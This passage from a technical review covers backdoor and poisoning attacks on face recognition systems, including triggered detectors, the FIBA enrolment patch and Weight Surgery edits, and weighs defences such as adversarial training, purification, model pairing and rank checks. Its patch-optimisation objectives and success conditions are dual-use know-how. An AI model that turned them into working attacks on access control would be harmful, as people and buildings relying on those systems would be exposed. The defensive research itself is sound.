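D measures how reliably the detector finds triggered faces, S is the share of these that pass anti-spoofing, and M is how often the system then matches two different people who both have the trigger. The formula counts detection and anti-spoofing only once, so it describes the attacker's visit after the insider has enrolled. The table gives results for one of the 20 systems.

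| Backdoored part | Trigger | Passed anti-spoofing | Matched | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | square patch | 35.5% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Detector (shifted landmarks) | sine wave | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector (false face) | sine wave | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% |
| Anti-spoofing model | square patch | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Anti-spoofing model | glasses | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
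| Anti-spoofing model | sine wave | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Backbone | square patch | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Backbone | sine wave | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |

The most successful backdoor was in the detector. When a face has the trigger, the detector returns landmarks rotated by 30 degrees, so the alignment step produces a tilted crop. The anti-spoofing model and the backbone are clean, but their training data contained no faces at such an angle, and the backbone gives different people's tilted faces similar embeddings. In the false-face version, the detector reports a face wherever the trigger appears, so the system compares two pictures of the same pattern.

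The sine wave, a striped pattern over the whole face, works partly as a disguise. A clean backbone already matched 89.6% of pairs with this pattern, and a backdoor in the backbone raised the rate only to 95.3%. With the small square patch, the backdoor raised the rate from 2.9% to 97.8%, but the clean anti-spoofing model stopped about four fifths of the faces with this patch. The best target therefore depends on the trigger and on how strict the other stages are.

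The anti-spoofing models were simple classifiers trained on public data, and Le Roux and colleagues acknowledge that commercial ones may be better. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) also finds this stage vulnerable, since replacing part of the training data with poisoned images kept anti-spoofing models from detecting particular spoofs.

The researchers then tested some triggers in front of a camera. Printed false-face triggers had a survival rate above 95%, but with the landmark attack the detector kept switching between correct and shifted landmarks. They also trained a backbone to respond to a beige sticky note and tested it with ten people. About 70% of attempts succeeded when enrolment and attack took place on the same day. The success rate fell to about 20% when they were on different days, probably because the lighting had changed.

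### One poisoned entry in the gallery

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes FIBA, an attack that needs no backdoored network. An insider enrols while wearing a printed patch, and the system stores the resulting embedding. Anyone who later wears the same patch can match that embedding. FIBA is distinct from FIDA, the attack on face encoders described earlier.

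The patch covers features that backbones rely on to tell people apart and replaces them with a pattern that everyone wearing it shares. If x_v is the insider's photograph, x_i are photographs of other people and ⊕ p means adding the patch, the attack looks for a patch that maximises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(F(x_i\oplus p),\,F(x_v\oplus p)\big).$$

Both of the images being compared contain the patch. If the patch gives every wearer's embedding a component of 0.85 in some shared direction and leaves the remainders unrelated, the embeddings of two wearers have a cosine similarity of 0.85² ≈ 0.72. If the insider had enrolled without the patch, the shared direction would also have to point towards the insider's own embedding, which is much harder to achieve on an unfamiliar backbone.

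Chen and colleagues tested this difference by computing patches on one small backbone and trying them on five others, with a cosine threshold of 0.35. With patches computed from CelebA-HQ photographs, between 92.2% and 99.98% of wearers matched the insider. With lower-quality photographs, the rate fell as low as 51.9%. A comparable patch aimed at the insider's ordinary photograph succeeded between 0.2% and 85.5% of the time on the same five backbones.

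They also tested five commercial services with digitally added patches. Three each accepted at least 99.6% of the altered faces, and the other two accepted 42.7% and 18.6%. With printed patches and 25 wearer-insider pairs, the success rate ranged from 8% to 96%, depending on the service and on how the insider had enrolled.

Five volunteers also wore the patches of five enrolled insiders in front of three access-control devices with liveness checks. Each of the 25 pairings of volunteer and insider was allowed up to three attempts. The devices accepted 13, 25 and 5 pairings. (The paper gives the first result as 42%, but 13 out of 25 is 52%.) When the volunteers also wore ordinary face masks, which hid most of their remaining features, all three devices accepted every pairing. Chen and colleagues therefore advise operators to ask people to remove their masks.

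Anti-spoofing was a greater obstacle in the system that Le Roux and colleagues tested. Only 24.9% of faces with a FIBA patch passed it. The backbone matched 97.1% of the pairs that got through, for a survival rate of 23.6%.

FIBA exploits a weakness in enrolment and does not alter the backbone file, so replacing that file with a verified copy would not stop the attack. Chen and colleagues recommend liveness checks and patch detection at enrolment, and a second factor such as a PIN at login. An operator who finds a poisoned entry can delete it and enrol the person again under supervision.

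### What a new head or a stricter threshold can fix

Replacing the classification head removes the problem if an attacker has poisoned only the head, but it does not correct a faulty embedding. A new comparison rule at the office door would still receive the embedding of an altered photograph, or one from a backbone modified by Weight Surgery.

A stricter threshold rejects some attackers but also some employees. In the earlier example, the altered image had a cosine of 0.875 with the attacker's copy of the employee's photograph. If the errors are unrelated, the altered image's cosine with the enrolled photograph is about 0.875 times the copy's cosine with it. Suppose the cosines of genuine comparisons are normally distributed with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the attacker's copy matches the enrolled photograph as well as a new photograph of the employee would. The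 error rates would then be roughly as follows.

| Cosine threshold | Genuine employees rejected | Altered images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 0.55 | 7% | 76% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 34% |

At the strictest setting, the door rejects almost a third of genuine attempts and still admits a third of the altered images. These numbers depend on the assumed distribution, but the difficulty is general, because an embedding close to the employee's will pass most thresholds that the employee passes.

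A stricter threshold helps even less against some attacks. When Weight Surgery merged two people in the earlier example, photographs of the two reached the same cosine as photographs of one person, 0.72, so no threshold could separate them. FIBA's success rate stayed high on most of the tested backbones until the threshold approached 0.7. A stricter threshold also makes dodging easier.

### Training a backbone to resist altered images

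Adversarial training adds altered images to a backbone's training, so that its embeddings change less under attack. With w for the backbone's weights and L for a training loss, the usual objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_w(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner step searches for the most damaging change to the image, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. If the inner search takes ten gradient steps, each training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. Kilany and Mahfouz add that a model trained against certain attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

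*StyleAT* (2026) applies the idea to pretrained face backbones. The attacks it is meant to resist include semantic attacks, which change meaningful features of a face instead of adding faint noise. Running the strongest version of the attack at every training step could make training impractical, so the method uses weaker, faster versions. It also has a separate loss term to preserve accuracy on clean images, which can conflict with resistance to attacks.

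Chen and colleagues ran into this conflict when they tried adversarial training against FIBA. They fine-tuned one backbone to keep different faces apart even when they all carried the same disturbance. At first the similarity between people wearing the patch fell, and accuracy on clean images dropped only slightly. As training continued, clean accuracy collapsed and the similarity rose again. They suspect that the backbone's accuracy depends on a few local features and that the training disrupted them. The loss may also have contributed, because it pushed apart every pair of images in a training batch, including pairs showing the same person.

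Some backbones have a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that pixel changes up to a stated size can't alter the decision. The guarantee does not cover a completely different image. Kim and colleagues generate new faces using similarity scores from the target system, and report that both adversarially trained and certifiably robust backbones remained vulnerable to this attack.

### Cleaning the image first

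An operator can also leave the backbone unchanged and clean each image before it reaches the model. A 2025 competition compared this approach with adversarial training directly, though imperfectly. Tremoço and colleagues computed attacks on an ArcFace model that was not among the entries, then used them to test four entries from three teams. The winning team blurred each image before passing it to FaceNet. Another team restored the image with a neural network, and the third used adversarial training.

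The table gives each team's best entry. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. All other rows give the attack's success rate.

| Test | Blurring | Restoration | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, equal error rate | 4.11% | 12.90% | 39.24% |
| Impersonation, noise computed at several scales | 6.10% | 10.86% | 47.08% |
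| Impersonation, noise in local patches | 19.84% | 13.87% | 46.82% |
| Dodging, noise computed at several scales | 14.00% | 20.81% | 41.30% |
| Dodging, noise in local patches | 40.63% | 27.57% | 41.15% |
| Dodging, grid of black lines | 71.09% | 73.15% | 53.83% |
| Dodging, changes to the most significant bits | 81.75% | 99.95% | 94.98% |

Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, so it largely removes a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 but leaves a smooth change over a larger area. This may be why the blurred system did worse against noise in patches. None of the entries performed well against the grid of lines or the bit changes, both of which visibly damage the image.

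The competition doesn't show how much protection each defence added. The teams used different backbones, and nobody tested the winning FaceNet without blurring. The adversarially trained system was so inaccurate on clean images that its results are weak evidence about adversarial training in general. All the attacks were generated on a surrogate model, and none took the defences into account. An attacker who knows about the blurring can include it when computing the gradient.

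Diffusion purification is a more elaborate way to clean images. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes two stages, first adding random noise to drown out the adversarial pattern and then removing both. In the usual notation, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;n,$$

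where n is random noise and a sets how much of the original remains. With a = 0.98 and pixel values from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14. That is about 18 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, more than twice the size of a perturbation of 8. But it also obscures facial details of similar strength, and the model may fill them in with plausible details that belong to nobody in particular. A small a removes more of the attack and more of the identity.

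*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls DiffPure, an early version of this method, the standard diffusion-based defence for images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) argues that adding equal noise everywhere damages normal pixels, while low noise fails to remove the attack, so its method varies the noise across the image. This method outperformed most earlier purification and adversarial training methods on three datasets, including in tests against a strong attack adapted to the defence. The datasets contained general images, so the result doesn't show how many genuine faces a recognition system would reject after purification.

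### Detecting altered images

Kilany and Mahfouz suggest limiting that drawback by purifying only the images that a detector of adversarial noise has flagged. The 2025 competition tested such detectors too. The best entry overall missed 0.19% of altered images and flagged 3.47% of clean ones. Another missed 8.73% but flagged only 0.43% of clean images.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 visits to a building involve an altered image. The first detector would catch nearly all 100 and raise about 3,470 false alarms. The second would catch about 91 and raise about 430. A false alarm would do less harm if the system only purified the flagged image than if it rejected the person. These detection rates, too, come from attacks that did not try to avoid detection.

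### Requiring two backbones to agree

An operator could require two separately trained backbones to accept the same image. The transfer results roughly indicate the benefit. In the 2025 tests between models with different architectures and losses, 57.7% of impersonation images fooled the second model, so a second check would stop about 42%. Zhong and Deng's strongest attack transferred about 90% of the time between models that were more alike, so a second check would stop only about 10% of those images.

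An attacker who knows both backbones can lower the distance on both at once, as attacks on groups of surrogate models already do. The second check also adds false rejections. If each backbone rejects 2% of genuine users, a system that requires both to accept will reject between 2% and 4%, depending on how often they reject the same people.

A second backbone can also reveal a backdoor in the first. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, run the same image through both and translate one embedding into the other's space. They can do this with a simple linear map because separately trained backbones arrange faces in similar ways. If e_A and e_B are the two embeddings, the agreement score is

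$$\cos\big(Me_A + c,\; e_B\big).$$

The matrix M and the vector c are learned from about 13,000 unlabelled face images. A low score means the models' embeddings of the face don't match. If a backdoor makes model A embed an impostor with a trigger as the victim, model B will usually still embed that person as the impostor.

The researchers paired FaceNet models with each other and with a MobileFaceNet model from InsightFace, a public collection of face recognition software. The backdoors worked for only one impostor and one victim, with either a large checkerboard or a small square as the trigger. The table shows the results at three thresholds. Its last column covers pairs of clean models, where the trigger should have no effect.

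| Clean images flagged | Backdoor images missed, average | Backdoor images missed, range | Triggered images flagged on clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 58.6% | 14.5–91.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 22.1% | 0.6–49.3% | 0–4.2% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 0–12.8% | 13.3–31.1% |

At the strictest of these false-alarm limits, the method misses most of the attacks. At the 5% limit, it catches nearly all of them but also flags many faces on which the pattern is harmless. In practice, people with partly covered faces might often trigger false alarms.

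Unnervik and colleagues think that weak backdoors explain some of the misses, because a backdoor that moves the embedding only part of the way to the victim causes less disagreement between the paired models. The miss rate also depended on which models were paired. For the large trigger at the 1% setting, pairing a backdoored FaceNet with a clean one missed 0.6% or 1.5% of attacks, depending on the direction of translation. Pairing it with the InsightFace model missed 36.6% or 49.3%. Similar models may be easier to translate between, but models from the same source are more likely to share a backdoor.

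Le Roux and colleagues expect the method to work against attacks in which anyone can use the trigger, but they say it needs at least one model known to be clean. The original experiments suggest that neither model has to be clean, because two FaceNet models with different backdoors still disagreed. At the 5% setting, the pair missed only 2.0% of attacks with the large trigger and 3.6% with the small one. If both models had the same backdoor, they could agree on the wrong person.

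### Could model pairing reveal Weight Surgery?

Unnervik and colleagues did not test Weight Surgery, but the geometry suggests that the direction of translation would matter. A map from the edited model to a clean one can't restore the component along the removed direction m. In the earlier example of a shattered person, the cosine between the edited and the original embedding is 0.53, while for most other people it stays close to 1. Even if the map were perfect for everyone else, the translated embeddings of that person's photographs would clearly differ from the clean model's embeddings.

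If the map runs from the clean model to the edited one, it can learn to remove the direction m as well. The two embeddings would then agree, and the defender would miss the backdoor. A defender could run the test in both directions, or restrict the map to rotations, which can't remove a direction. The test also needs photographs of the affected person.

### Stopping a backdoor during training

A developer who trains a backbone can look for poisoned data before the model learns the backdoor. One method searches for outliers among the embeddings of training images, but it has difficulty detecting subtle backdoors, according to *From Detection to Correction* (2025).

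Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a backbone trained from scratch usually learns a poisoned identity faster than ordinary ones. Their method, Early Identity Pruning, therefore removes the best-recognised identity every 500 batches until ten are gone. On five architectures, the backdoor's success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000, and final accuracy was similar to that of normal training. Nine of the ten removed identities were harmless, a small loss in a dataset with thousands of people. The experiment did not include an attacker who knew about the pruning.

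They also recommend using many identities and limiting the number of images per person. In one test, poisoning 0.05% of the training images gave an attack success rate of at least 99.5%, while poisoning 0.01% gave at most 4.2%. In a dataset of five million images, these shares are 2,500 and 500 images, so a limit of 500 images per person would keep a single poisoned identity to at most 0.01% of the dataset.

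### Checking a downloaded backbone

Weight Surgery involves no training, so a developer who downloads an edited backbone has to inspect the file or its behaviour. One check uses the rank of the last matrix, which the edit lowers. Suppose the matrix A stretches the first of two numbers by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, and the attacker removes the direction m = (0.6, 0.8). Then

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad PA=\begin{pmatrix}1.28&-0.48\\-0.96&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

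The second row of PA is −0.75 times the first, so all its outputs lie on one line and the rank has fallen from 2 to 1. In a backbone with 512 output numbers, one such edit lowers the rank from 512 to 511 if the original matrix had full rank. Zehavi and colleagues describe a variant that a rank check does not detect, so a normal rank does not prove that a file is clean.

A defender without access to the weights could look for a missing direction in the embeddings of many faces. This would be harder on the newer backbones whose embeddings already lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, because several directions would be nearly empty even without an attack.

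Checking where a file came from avoids some of these problems. A publisher can list a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if even one weight does. A digital signature also ties the file to the publisher's key. These checks reveal changes made after publication, but an attacker who uploads an edited backbone as an improved version can supply a valid hash for it, so the developer also has to verify that the publisher is trustworthy.

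If the original backbone is available, the developer can use it instead of the new one, or subtract its last matrix from the new backbone's. A basic shattering attack produces a difference of −mmᵀA, which has rank 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would usually change the matrix in many directions, so a rank-1 difference would be suspicious, although the disguised variant might not produce one. But if the original developer trained on poisoned data, the hash, the signature and the comparison would all look normal.
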